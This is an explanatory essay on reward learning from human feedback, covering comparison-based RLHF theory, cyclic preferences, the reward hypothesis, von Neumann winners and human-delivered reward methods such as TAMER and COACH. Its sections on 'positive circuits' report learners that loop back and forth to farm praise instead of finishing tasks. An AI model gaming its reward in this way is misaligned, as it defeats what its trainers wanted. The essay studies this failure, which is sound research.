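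The guarantee assumes that the true reward function is on the list, that the algorithm tolerates small errors, and that the curve is known and never flat. Wang, Liu and Jin's two impossibility examples both break the last assumption, one with an unknown curve and the other with a curve that is flat except for a jump at 0. Step 3 also requires independent answers to the same question. One person asked a hundred times would probably repeat the first answer, so in practice the question would have to go to many people with the same preferences.

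The main weakness of Wang, Liu and Jin's result is that its bound on the number of comparisons grows as the Bradley–Terry curve flattens. The curve's slope is 0.25 where two runs are equally good, but only about 0.000045 where their scores differ by 10, as they can in ten-step episodes if each step can earn up to 1. Because the bound is inversely proportional to the square of the slope, it is about 30 million times larger at the smaller slope. Wang, Liu and Jin acknowledge that the number of comparisons may grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Their result therefore shows that learning from comparisons need not require more experience, but not that it requires a reasonable amount of human work.

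The fixed reference causes part of this difficulty. Once the policy is good, it beats a random run nearly every time, so the comparisons barely distinguish a good policy from a better one. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) periodically replace the reference with the latest version of the policy. They also encourage the learner to try answers that might have a high chance of winning, rather than a high reward. They prove that the number of comparisons then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, which earlier researchers had suspected was impossible. Their proof covers single answers to prompts, so it doesn't remove the exponential growth for tasks with many steps.

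### Feedback once per episode

When people compare complete episodes, even a learner that knew every episode's score exactly would have only one number per episode, not one per step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies how much this hinders learning by comparing learners that observe each reward with learners that observe only the total.

One algorithm needs about CdH³/ε² episodes, which is only about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with a reward at every step. Here d now measures the complexity of both the reward and value functions, and C is the environment's *coverability*, which is low if one fixed mixture of experience could represent everywhere any policy might go. The same bound holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how noisy the answers are.

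To work out which steps deserve credit, the algorithm follows its current policy for part of the episode and then switches to a fixed reference policy. It repeats this for every possible switching point. If switching after step 5 gives a higher total than switching after step 4, following the current policy at step 5 probably helped.

The algorithm is simpler when an action in a given state always has the same result. Each reward then equals the Q-value of the action taken minus the value of the next state. The learner can add up these differences and compare the sum with the observed total, so it doesn't need a separate reward model.

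In other tasks, learning without per-step rewards takes far more episodes. Chen, Jia and colleagues constructed a family of two-step tasks in which the learner knows how the environment works but not the reward, which depends on d unknown numbers. The learner needs about d²/ε² episodes if it sees a reward after each step, but a number that grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total. Adding up the two rewards makes the problem as hard as finding the peak of a function that is flat over most of its range, so most episodes give almost no information about where the peak is. Comparisons give even less information than totals, so learning from them also takes exponentially many episodes. Such tasks must have very high coverability, or the positive result would apply to them too.

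The positive result also depends on choosing the rewards and values together. The algorithm looks for a pair that fits the observed totals, is internally consistent, and gives the starting state as high a value as possible. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first and then choosing optimistic values can fail completely, because a wrong reward model may keep the learner from the experience that would correct it, however many episodes it runs. Most RLHF systems fit the reward model separately, so this guarantee doesn't cover them, although a worst-case example doesn't show how often they fail this way in practice.

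## What if people's preferences fit no reward function?

TD learning and Bradley–Terry fitting both assume that a single number underlies the feedback, which the learner observes in TD learning and infers in Bradley–Terry fitting. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, point out that scoring a run by the sum of its rewards makes learning practical. If the scores of different runs were unrelated, the learner would have to see every possible run in at least one comparison, and a task with three states, two actions and ten steps can have up to 60 million runs. But people's preferences may not fit the assumption that a run's score is the sum of its rewards.

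### A cycle that no scores can fit

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers to one prompt. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds chance of winning requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. A must therefore score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. These gaps add up to about 2.08, but for any set of scores, the gaps around a cycle add up to 0.

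The learner can still look for the best fit. Suppose people compare each pair equally often and the three scores start out equal. A beats B 2/3 of the time, where the model predicts 1/2, so those results raise A's score in proportion to 2/3 − 1/2. A loses to C equally often, which lowers its score by the same amount. The gains and losses also cancel for B and C, so no score moves. Equal scores are therefore the best fit, and the model predicts even odds for every pair.

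If people compare A with B three times as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting scores are about 0.39 for A, 0.19 for C and 0 for B. A now ranks first, although people still prefer C to A two thirds of the time. Whoever chose how often to compare each pair has unintentionally determined the ranking.

### Where the cycles come from

One person's preferences can form a cycle when they compare options on several features. Suppose a robot can walk in three ways, A, B, and C. From best to worst, the walks rank A, B, C for speed; B, C, A for stability; and C, A, B for energy use. Someone who picks the walk that is better on two of the three features will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* cites experiments that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969 as evidence that people's preferences can be cyclic.

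A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every member's are consistent. If three raters each rank the options by a different one of the three features, each option beats the next by two votes to one, which gives the two-thirds cycle above. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the 18th century. More careful raters wouldn't remove the cycle, because nobody has made a mistake.

Pooled comparisons can also hide what the raters disagree about. Suppose half of them rank three options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but A is nobody's favourite. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that pairwise comparisons from a mixed population can't identify the different preferences in it, and that the learner needs rankings of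 three or more options.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, in its model of randomly drawn preferences, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The proof divides the answers into small groups, each with at least a fixed chance of forming a cycle. For example, three raters who rank three answers at random produce a cycle about 5.6% of the time. With 300 answers there are 100 separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is over 99%. Real raters agree much more than random ones, and a cycle among poor answers does little harm if some other answer beats them all.

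Even preferences that contain no cycle can fail to fit any scores. Suppose someone values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, but gives the comparison between A and C only half as much attention as the other two. Their choices imply a gap of 1 for every pair, but no scores can fit this, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to 2. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that uneven attention usually has this effect, and that the fitted scores can reverse the person's considered ranking.

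A less detailed reward model may hide the problem but can't solve it. If the model can't distinguish A from C, it has to give them the same score, which removes the cycle but ignores people's preference for C. Dong and colleagues prove that finer distinctions reduce the error from ignoring such preferences but expose more cycles. For preferences about jokes and types of sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

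### When does a reward function exist?

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences this is true of. They consider preferences between gambles, meaning probability distributions over histories, and require five conditions:

1. Completeness: the person can judge any two gambles, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
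2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

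The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee a numerical score for every complete history. The fifth lets the learner compute this score one step at a time, as a reward plus a discounted score for the rest of the history, which is the form of the TD target. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward and discount factor for each step reproduce those preferences.

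The passenger who judges a taxi ride by its worst moment violates the fifth condition. After a terrifying swerve, the passenger no longer cares whether the rest of the ride is smooth or slightly bumpy, so the factor would have to be 0. But it can't be 0, because the passenger still cares whether the taxi crashes. The designer can fix this by including the worst moment so far in the state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) finds that under a weaker version of the condition, the learner may need a second signal, which multiplies later rewards.

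The usual defence of transitivity is that cyclic preferences make no sense as a goal. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up where they started with less money. People do make inconsistent choices, but Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are distinct from how they behave in pursuing them. This distinction helps a designer who has thought carefully about a reward, but it helps much less when a machine learns from comparisons, because the machine has only people's choices to learn from.

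Completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options, is harder to defend. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't express a goal with incomparable parts. Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. A judge who finds a just sentence and a merciful one equally good should prefer whichever is slightly improved, but a judge who can't compare them may still be unable to choose. Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs that people marked "can't tell", but their reward model still gave both clips a score and so ranked them.

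Sensible goals can also violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to carry as many passengers as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A carries 20 passengers a day and uses 10 units, plan B carries 30 and uses 12, and plan C carries 10 and uses 8. The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But if it tosses a coin each day to choose between B and C, it averages 20 passengers and 10 units. It prefers this to tossing between A and C, which averages only 15 passengers. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can violate continuity too.

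It is therefore reasonable to doubt that even one careful person meets all five conditions. The conditions are least plausible for a group, because pooled votes can form a cycle even when every member meets all five.

### Comparison as a game

*Optimizing with comparisons*, an early note by Christiano on Arbital, proposes a way to optimise using comparisons without any scores. He treats a comparison as a game in which two players each choose an option, the player with the better option wins, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The same learner can play both sides. If each option has a score and the payoff is the difference in scores, the best strategy is to choose the highest-scoring option, as in ordinary optimisation. If the comparisons form a cycle, the game still has a *minimax* solution, which is the strategy that does best against the strongest possible opponent.

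For policies, this solution is called the *von Neumann winner*. It is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy. One always exists, but it may have to choose at random. The table gives each policy's chance of winning in the two-thirds cycle.

| **Policy** | **Against A** | **Against B** | **Against C** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
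| Always B | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Always C | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Each a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last policy is the only von Neumann winner. A policy that chooses A more often than B loses to C on average, one that chooses B more often than C loses to A, and one that chooses C more often than A loses to B. But the Bradley–Terry scores rate all four policies equally.

The two methods can also lead to different choices. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If people compare every pair equally often, A gets the highest Bradley–Terry score because it wins 65% of its comparisons. A learner that maximises this score will always choose A, even though C usually beats it. The von Neumann winner chooses C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each. A's large win over B matters little here because a good opponent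 rarely chooses B.

According to Arbital's note, the minimax solution is the only one that could be sensible for such comparisons, though this doesn't make it sensible. Christiano argues for accepting it because no alternative reliably outperforms any option it chooses. For every rival, there is some plausible third option against which the chosen one does better than the rival does. Wang, Liu and Jin add that the von Neumann winner is the only solution that satisfies two consistency conditions from voting theory.

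When a true reward does exist, the von Neumann winner can earn less on average than the best policy, unless the result of every action is certain. For example, the policies X, Y and Z from the previous section beat each other in a circle, although Z earns the most on average. If these are the only choices, the von Neumann winner uses Z about 71% of the time, X 24% and Y 5%. It earns 0.265 on average, while always using Z would earn 0.3.

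The game also doesn't determine how much a minority's preferences should count. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the von Neumann winner always chooses A, and the other 40% never get what they want.

To find the von Neumann winner in a task with many steps, Wang, Liu and Jin give each player a separate copy of the task, which the other player cannot affect. The payoff depends on which run a person prefers. When that preference depends only on how the runs end, two reinforcement learners can play the game using numerical rewards. The learner with the preferred ending receives 1, the other receives 0, and every earlier step earns 0. The reward for a given ending changes as the opponent changes, so each learner needs an algorithm that can handle rewards an adversary might choose.

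*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the same idea to language models. It fits a model that takes in two answers and predicts which one people prefer, so the model can represent cyclic preferences. This model also depends less than a reward model does on which comparisons are in the data.

### When an ordering still has a best policy

Some preferences that no reward function expresses still have a best policy, without randomisation or a game. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) proves this for tasks of limited length if the person can rank all gambles without cycles and the ranking is *consistent*. Consistency is a weaker form of independence, which requires that if B is at least as good as A, mixing both with the same third gamble never makes A's mixture better than B's. The learner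 can then find the best policy by choosing the best action at the last step and working backwards, without assigning any values.

For example, a person may want the safest policy and consider speed only when two policies are equally safe. No reward function can express this preference over all gambles, because if speed has any weight, a gain in speed can outweigh a small enough loss of safety. But in a task with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on safety still makes the right policy optimal, so the difference may not matter to a designer.

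A person can rank every option without cycles and still have preferences that fit no reward function. Suppose a person wants a robot never to press a button, but after a coin lands heads, they want it to press the button as often as possible. No policy is best both before and after the toss. The consistency condition rules out such reversals, but the theorem still excludes preferences with incomparable options or cycles.

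### Markov decision contests

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) allows cyclic preferences in tasks of any length. Its *Markov decision contest* replaces the reward function with a *preference margin*, a number that measures how much better one step (a state together with an action) is than another. To compare two policies, it averages the margin over all pairs of steps, one from each policy, weighted by how often each policy takes its step in the long run. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero. A margin of zero can mean either indifference or no preference at all, and the framework doesn't distinguish the two.

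An ordinary reward is the special case in which A's margin over C equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. If the learner uses Bradley–Terry percentages as margins, the best policy can change. For example, a 20% chance of a reward of 10 is worth more on average than a guaranteed reward of 1, but it wins only about 42% of comparisons. The learner can avoid this problem by first converting the percentages into score gaps.

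Colaço Carr and colleagues prove three results, on the condition that every fixed policy eventually settles into one recurring set of states:

- Some optimal policy depends only on the present state, although it may choose its actions at random.
- A computer can find an optimal policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. With 20 states and 4 actions, their method solves a problem with 101 variables, while the standard approach has to consider about a trillion policies.
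- A simple algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, approaches an optimal policy. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the guaranteed maximum error. (This result also requires that the policies don't visit states in a fixed rhythm.)

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. It runs the current policy and records the steps that the policy takes.
2. It gives each step a number, the step's average margin over the recorded ones.
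3. It learns values from these numbers as if they were rewards.
4. It makes actions with higher values more likely.

The third step can use any method of estimating values, including TD learning. However, the values change with the policy. In the two-thirds cycle, C gets a high value when the policy mostly chooses A, B when it mostly chooses C, and A when it mostly chooses B. The policy may therefore keep cycling through the three options, so the algorithm returns an average over all the rounds.

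Colaço Carr and colleagues tested two versions of the algorithm against an earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, on 13 simulated robot tasks, most of them 2,048 steps long. Eleven tasks used ordinary rewards, converted into margins. The first version learned more efficiently than the earlier method on six of these and less efficiently on one. The second learned more efficiently on seven and less efficiently on one. Both versions learned more efficiently on the other two tasks, which had cyclic preferences. In one of those, a walking robot's high posture beat fast movement, fast movement beat stability, and stability beat high posture. The optimal policy divides its time equally among the three, and both versions came closer to this than the earlier method did.

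Much of the advantage probably comes from more detailed feedback. The earlier method receives one preference per episode and spreads it over every step, while the new one compares individual steps. When the researchers averaged the feedback over longer stretches, performance fell on most tasks.

The advantage remained when the algorithms had to learn the preferences from 100,000 comparisons per task, but a program made those comparisons. A person who spent four seconds on each comparison would need about 111 hours per task.

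## What goes wrong when a person supplies the reward numbers?

Most of the trouble with comparisons comes from turning an ordering into numbers. A person could avoid this by watching the robot and pressing one key for reward and another for punishment, with an ordinary reinforcement learner counting each press as +1 or −1. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, mention successes with a prosthetic arm and a program that learned how to behave in an online chat room. In other cases the learner has collected plenty of reward while failing at the task, even though the trainer was trying to help and the algorithm maximised the reward correctly.

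### Acting on the next reward alone

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe a cautious method called TAMER, which they had introduced in 2009. It works in three steps:

1. It assigns each key press to the behaviour that probably caused it. People take time to react, so TAMER divides the press among the steps that happened a fraction of a second earlier.
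2. It fits a model that predicts the person's reward for each action in each state, using the divided presses as labels.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores whatever might follow.

TAMER therefore sets the discount factor, γ, to 0. The TD target r + γV(s′) becomes r, so the learner doesn't bootstrap, and its reward model is also its estimate of Q. This makes learning easier, but the trainer has to teach every move. A learner that looks ahead could work out a route from a single reward at the goal, and might find a better route than the one the trainer had in mind.

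Knox and Stone noticed that everyone who had trained a machine on human reward had discounted future reward steeply. When a programmer writes the reward function, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9. With human trainers, researchers had used 0, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. One group had used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its value. Nobody had pointed out or explained this pattern.

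### Why a far-sighted learner goes round in circles

Suppose the robot starts in square A of the corridor, three steps from the exit. The trainer gives +1 for every step forward and −0.5 for every step back. Whether these rewards teach the robot to reach the exit depends on γ.

| **γ** | **Stepping forward and back for ever** | **Walking to the exit** |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0.99 | about 25 | about 3 |

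Stepping forward and then back earns a net 0.5, and a far-sighted robot can repeat this indefinitely, whereas leaving ends the supply of reward. In this example, the best policy is never to leave if γ is above about 0.82. With γ at 0.99, the trainer would have to give a reward of about 25 for the final step to make leaving the better choice, and with γ at 1 no finite reward would be enough. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem, where a positive circuit is a loop of behaviour that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward.

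Most trainers praise more than they punish, which makes such loops likely. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal that Knox and Stone cite, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when the learner was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone found the same in 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, and the other person gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment even though their programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

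### Testing the discount factor

Knox and Stone first reused the reward models of the 19 people who had taught the hill-climbing task, giving each model to a TD learner and varying γ. All 19 learners with γ at 1, and 18 with γ at 0.99, ended with the worst possible performance, never reaching the top within the limit of 400 steps. The learners earned more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they weren't failing to learn. However, these people had trained a learner that counted only the next reward, and they might have taught differently if it had also counted later rewards.

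In the second experiment, 42 people therefore trained a learner that was already using the γ under test: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The task was to cross a 30-square grid, which took at least 19 steps. The learner, VI-TAMER, takes its rewards from TAMER's model but plans by *value iteration*, which uses a known map of the task to compute a bootstrapped target for every state. It updated all 30 squares about 40 times per step, so its policy was nearly optimal for the rewards the trainer had given so far.

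Performance fell as the discount factor γ rose. Agents reached the goal all five times significantly less often with γ at 0.9 or 1 than with γ at 0, although each group had only seven to ten trainers. The reward models of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit, a loop of behavior whose total reward is positive.

Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't working and changed their approach. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect. But half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit. Making every reward negative would remove the circuits, but it would also give the learner an incentive to end the task as soon as possible, even by failing, as a robot could by falling down a hole.

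### Making the task continue

Knox and Stone's remedy is to return the robot to square A whenever it reaches the exit, and to have the learner count the rewards that follow as a consequence of leaving. In the corridor, always stepping forward now earns 1 per step forever, worth 100 when γ is 0.99, while stepping forward and back is still worth about 25. A general surplus of praise also stops mattering, because adding a constant to every reward can't change the best policy in a task that never ends.

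Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Agents did about equally well at every γ below 1, and the group at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. To test what the successful agents had learned, Knox and Stone blocked the usual route near the goal. Of the 19 agents trained at 0.99, 9 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. The far-sighted agents had apparently learned where the goal was as well as which moves the trainer liked.

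The remedy worked less well when the learner couldn't keep all its values up to date. Most TD methods mainly update the states the learner visits, and updating every state is rarely practical in a large task. Knox and Stone imitated this with a planner that concentrated on squares near the robot. With this planner, the robot took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that praise was again responsible. All values started at 0, so squares where the robot had been praised looked better than those it had never seen. The robot stayed near the praised squares, and the trainer had no chance to praise it close to the goal.

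Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but the robot would then seem to ignore its trainer. For practical use, Knox and Stone still recommend learning from the immediate reward alone.

A better optimiser can do more harm when the reward describes the wrong objective. In a version of the task with a pit as well as a goal, where episodes ended at either, the weaker planner outperformed VI-TAMER, probably because it was less likely to find the positive circuits.

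### Praise as a comment

Generosity explains why positive circuits are so common, but people also create them when they aren't generous. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden. The world had nine squares, and the right route took four steps. After each move, the trainer chose a response on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to some treats (+1).

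In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. Their responses averaged −0.03, so they punished about as much as they rewarded. But 36 of them created at least one positive circuit, according to their own opinions about which combinations of praise and scolding a dog would enjoy. A dog that followed the path, turned back through the garden and returned to the start would have earned 1.20 on average for the loop.

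The trainers fell into two main groups. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, and sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A dog could keep earning rewards from the second group forever by pacing up and down. Making the task continue wouldn't prevent this unless these trainers gave more for reaching the house. In an earlier analysis of the same responses, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues found only one person whose pattern of feedback would suit a learner that maximises reward.

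People might have meant treats as incentives and words as comments. To test this, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale with only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, and another 40 a scale with only praise and scolding. Positive circuits appeared in 36 cases with the physical scale and 35 with the verbal one, so the kind of response made no clear difference.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which people taught learners that responded to their feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three versions, with 180 people each. Some learners maximised reward, using either Q-learning or planning. Others treated feedback as evidence about what the trainer wanted. The second kind starts with a list of possible target policies. Praise for a move makes the policies that include it more probable, and punishment makes them less probable. Because this learner never adds rewards together,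 it doesn't learn to repeat a loop to collect more of them.

People taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they were much less successful at getting the reward-maximising kind to enter the house, because those learners kept going back for more praise. Their trainers could have stopped this by praising the early steps less, but they didn't reduce that praise any more than the other trainers did. A simulated trainer eventually taught all the reward-maximising learners the task by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing mistakes. People behaved in much the same way when the learner was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog.

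Trainers do, however, gradually stop rewarding a learner that has mastered a task. After a dog had performed perfectly for seven days in a row, the long loop through the garden no longer earned significantly more than 0, although people still rewarded the intermediate steps at about 0.4 on the scale. The praise may decrease too slowly to prevent every loop.

### COACH and the changing standard

MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that trainers judge a move against what the learner usually does. They told people that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at a task, and showed it behaving that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. The table gives people's average response to the first step of that route, on a scale from −50 to 50.

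| **Earlier behaviour** | **Average response to the same step** |
|---|---|
| Bad | +10 |
| Alright | −18 |
| Good | −11 |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the same step that the others criticized. No fixed reward for that step could explain both responses.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is closer to an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. For the coin-tossing robot in square C, going right has an advantage of 0.264, so it deserves praise. Once the robot always goes right, its advantage is 0 and the trainer can stop responding. Going left now has an advantage of −0.19 and deserves a rebuke.

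Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses this idea to remove the critic. An ordinary actor-critic learner adjusts its policy with the TD error, which on average equals the advantage when the values are right. COACH uses the person's number, f, in its place:

change in the policy's weights = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. In the words of the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), "the human replaces the critic".

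When a trainer praises a mastered action less and less, it matters how the learner treats silence. Suppose a TAMER learner predicts a reward of 1 for the right action and 0.3 for a clumsy one that the trainer once encouraged. The trainer then stops responding, and the learner counts each silent step as a reward of 0. If each update halves the gap between prediction and reward, the prediction for the right action falls to 0.5 and then 0.25. That is below 0.3, so the learner goes back to the clumsy action. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER unlearned behaviour in this way in their robot study. With COACH, they trained a small wheeled robot to perform five behaviours, although it made a decision every 33 milliseconds from noisy camera images.

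The evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy is stronger than the evidence that it equals the advantage. If feedback equalled the advantage, the dog that had been alright all along should have received about 0 for doing the same thing again, and the good dog that got worse should have received the harshest response. Instead, the alright dog received −18 and the good dog −11, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The praise of about 0.4 that Ho and colleagues found after a week of perfect behaviour is also too high to match the advantage. Feedback seems to combine a judgement of progress with a judgement of whether the action was correct.

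This matters for COACH because it is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, and that guarantee assumes the feedback equals Q or the advantage on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether people give feedback about rewards, policies or advantages. They proved that a variant, episodic COACH, converges for all three, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which kind a trainer will give.

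### Which assumptions of TD learning fail?

When a person rewards a robot by pressing keys, each press is recorded as a number, which meets the most basic requirement of a TD update. Several of TD learning's other assumptions fail, but the algorithm still runs normally, and its TD errors can shrink to zero while the robot walks in circles.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) uses a jar of honey to distinguish rewards from values. Opening the jar is valuable only because it leads to eating the honey, so the values of the two actions have to be consistent. Their rewards don't have to be related this way. A learner adds up rewards, so if praise given as a reward indicates an action's value, the learner counts the same benefit repeatedly.

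Even when a trainer makes no mistakes, learning can go badly wrong if the learner treats the trainer's values as rewards. In the corridor, suppose γ is 0.9 and the trainer rewards each move with its exact Q-value under "always go right". Going right earns 0.81 from A, 0.9 from B and 1 from C, and going left from C earns 0.81. TAMER picks the move with the larger number in each square and walks straight out. A TD learner adds the numbers up, so it values leaving from C at 1 and moving back and forth between C and B at about 8.5.

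In TD learning, the average reward is supposed to depend only on the state and the action. In an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, the rewards people gave a virtual dog also depended on what the dog had done in earlier rounds. A TD learner that stores old feedback will therefore mix judgements made by different standards.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning relies on a constant reward scale, but a person's scale can drift. In the dog experiments, people praised a correct step less as the days went on, even though the step was as useful as before. A TD learner would wrongly lower its estimate of the step's value.

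**The learner treats silence as a reward of 0**, but a silent trainer may be satisfied, tired or still reacting. Ho and colleagues give the example of a toddler whose mother encourages her to open a box and then leaves the room. The child keeps trying because she took the encouragement to mean that she was making progress. A learner that was trying only to get encouragement would eventually stop.

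The most damaging assumption is that the learner should maximise the reward, because learners that are better at maximising it produce worse results. In the first version of the interactive dog experiment, people had less success training learners that could plan than training Q-learners, which were slower to find loops of actions that earned net positive reward.

People's numbers can still be useful despite these failures. The human ratings in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* were inconsistent but still produced good policies. Those raters scored behaviour rather than coaching a learner move by move, so they probably had less reason to offer encouragement.

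## When people compare two clips, are they judging rewards or decisions?

People who train a robot by pressing keys often respond to how good a move was, and people who compare clips may do something similar. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, which Knox and colleagues call its *partial return*. They propose instead that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. COACH also treats feedback as a judgement of decisions, but it compares a move with the learner's current policy rather than the best one.

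Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash when the clip begins but escapes with a scrape. Only the second car loses any reward during its clip, so the first clip has the larger sum of rewards. Most people would probably still prefer the second clip, because its driver did as well as possible and the other driver is about to hit a wall.

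### Regret is a TD error with its sign reversed

Let V\* be the value of a state under the best policy. If each action has a predictable result and there is no discounting, the regret of a step from s to s′ with reward r is

V\*(s) − [r + V\*(s′)].

A step's regret is how much it reduced the best return the learner could still get, counting the reward r it earned. This equals the TD error, r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s), with its sign reversed. V\* gives the true values under the best policy, whereas an ordinary TD learner has to use its current estimates.

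When the regrets of a clip's steps are added up, the value of each state in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these values cancel. What remains is

regret = V\*(start) − [summed reward + V\*(end)].

Suppose the robot in the corridor gets a reward of −1 for every step until it leaves. The highest total rewards it can get from squares A, B and C are then −3, −2 and −1. For the cars, suppose a scrape gives a reward of −5 and a crash gives −100.

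| **Clip** | **Summed reward** | **V\*(start)** | **V\*(end)** | **Regret** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes from A to B to C | −2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Robot goes from C to B to A | −2 | −1 | −3 | 4 |
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The two robot clips have the same summed reward, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly between them. The regret model instead uses each clip's negative regret as its score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The clips' regrets differ by 4, so this model predicts a 98% chance that a person will prefer the clip in which the robot approaches the exit.

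A TD learner that observes only the −1 rewards has to reach the exit, probably many times, before it estimates a higher value for C than for A. A person who prefers the first robot clip already knows that C is better. If people judge by regret, their comparisons reflect the long-run estimates that TD learning has to build from experience.

When an action can have several results, the regret given by the formula above depends on luck as well as on the decision. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 1% chance of paying 100. Buying one loses 1 on average, but a clip of someone buying a winning ticket has a summed reward of 98 and, by the formula, a regret of −98. Knox and colleagues therefore replace r + V\*(s′) with its average over the possible results, which is Q\*(s, a), the action's value under the best policy. The regret of a step becomes V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is the negative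 of the action's advantage. Buying a ticket then has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses.

The two models sometimes agree. If results are predictable and both clips run from the same starting state to the end of the episode, V\*(start) is the same for both and V\*(end) is 0, so the clip with the larger sum of rewards also has less regret.

### What regret would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the best policies. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips of some fixed length. It requires only that raters choose the clip with less regret more than half the time and choose evenly between clips with equal regret, so it covers both noisy raters and raters who never make mistakes.

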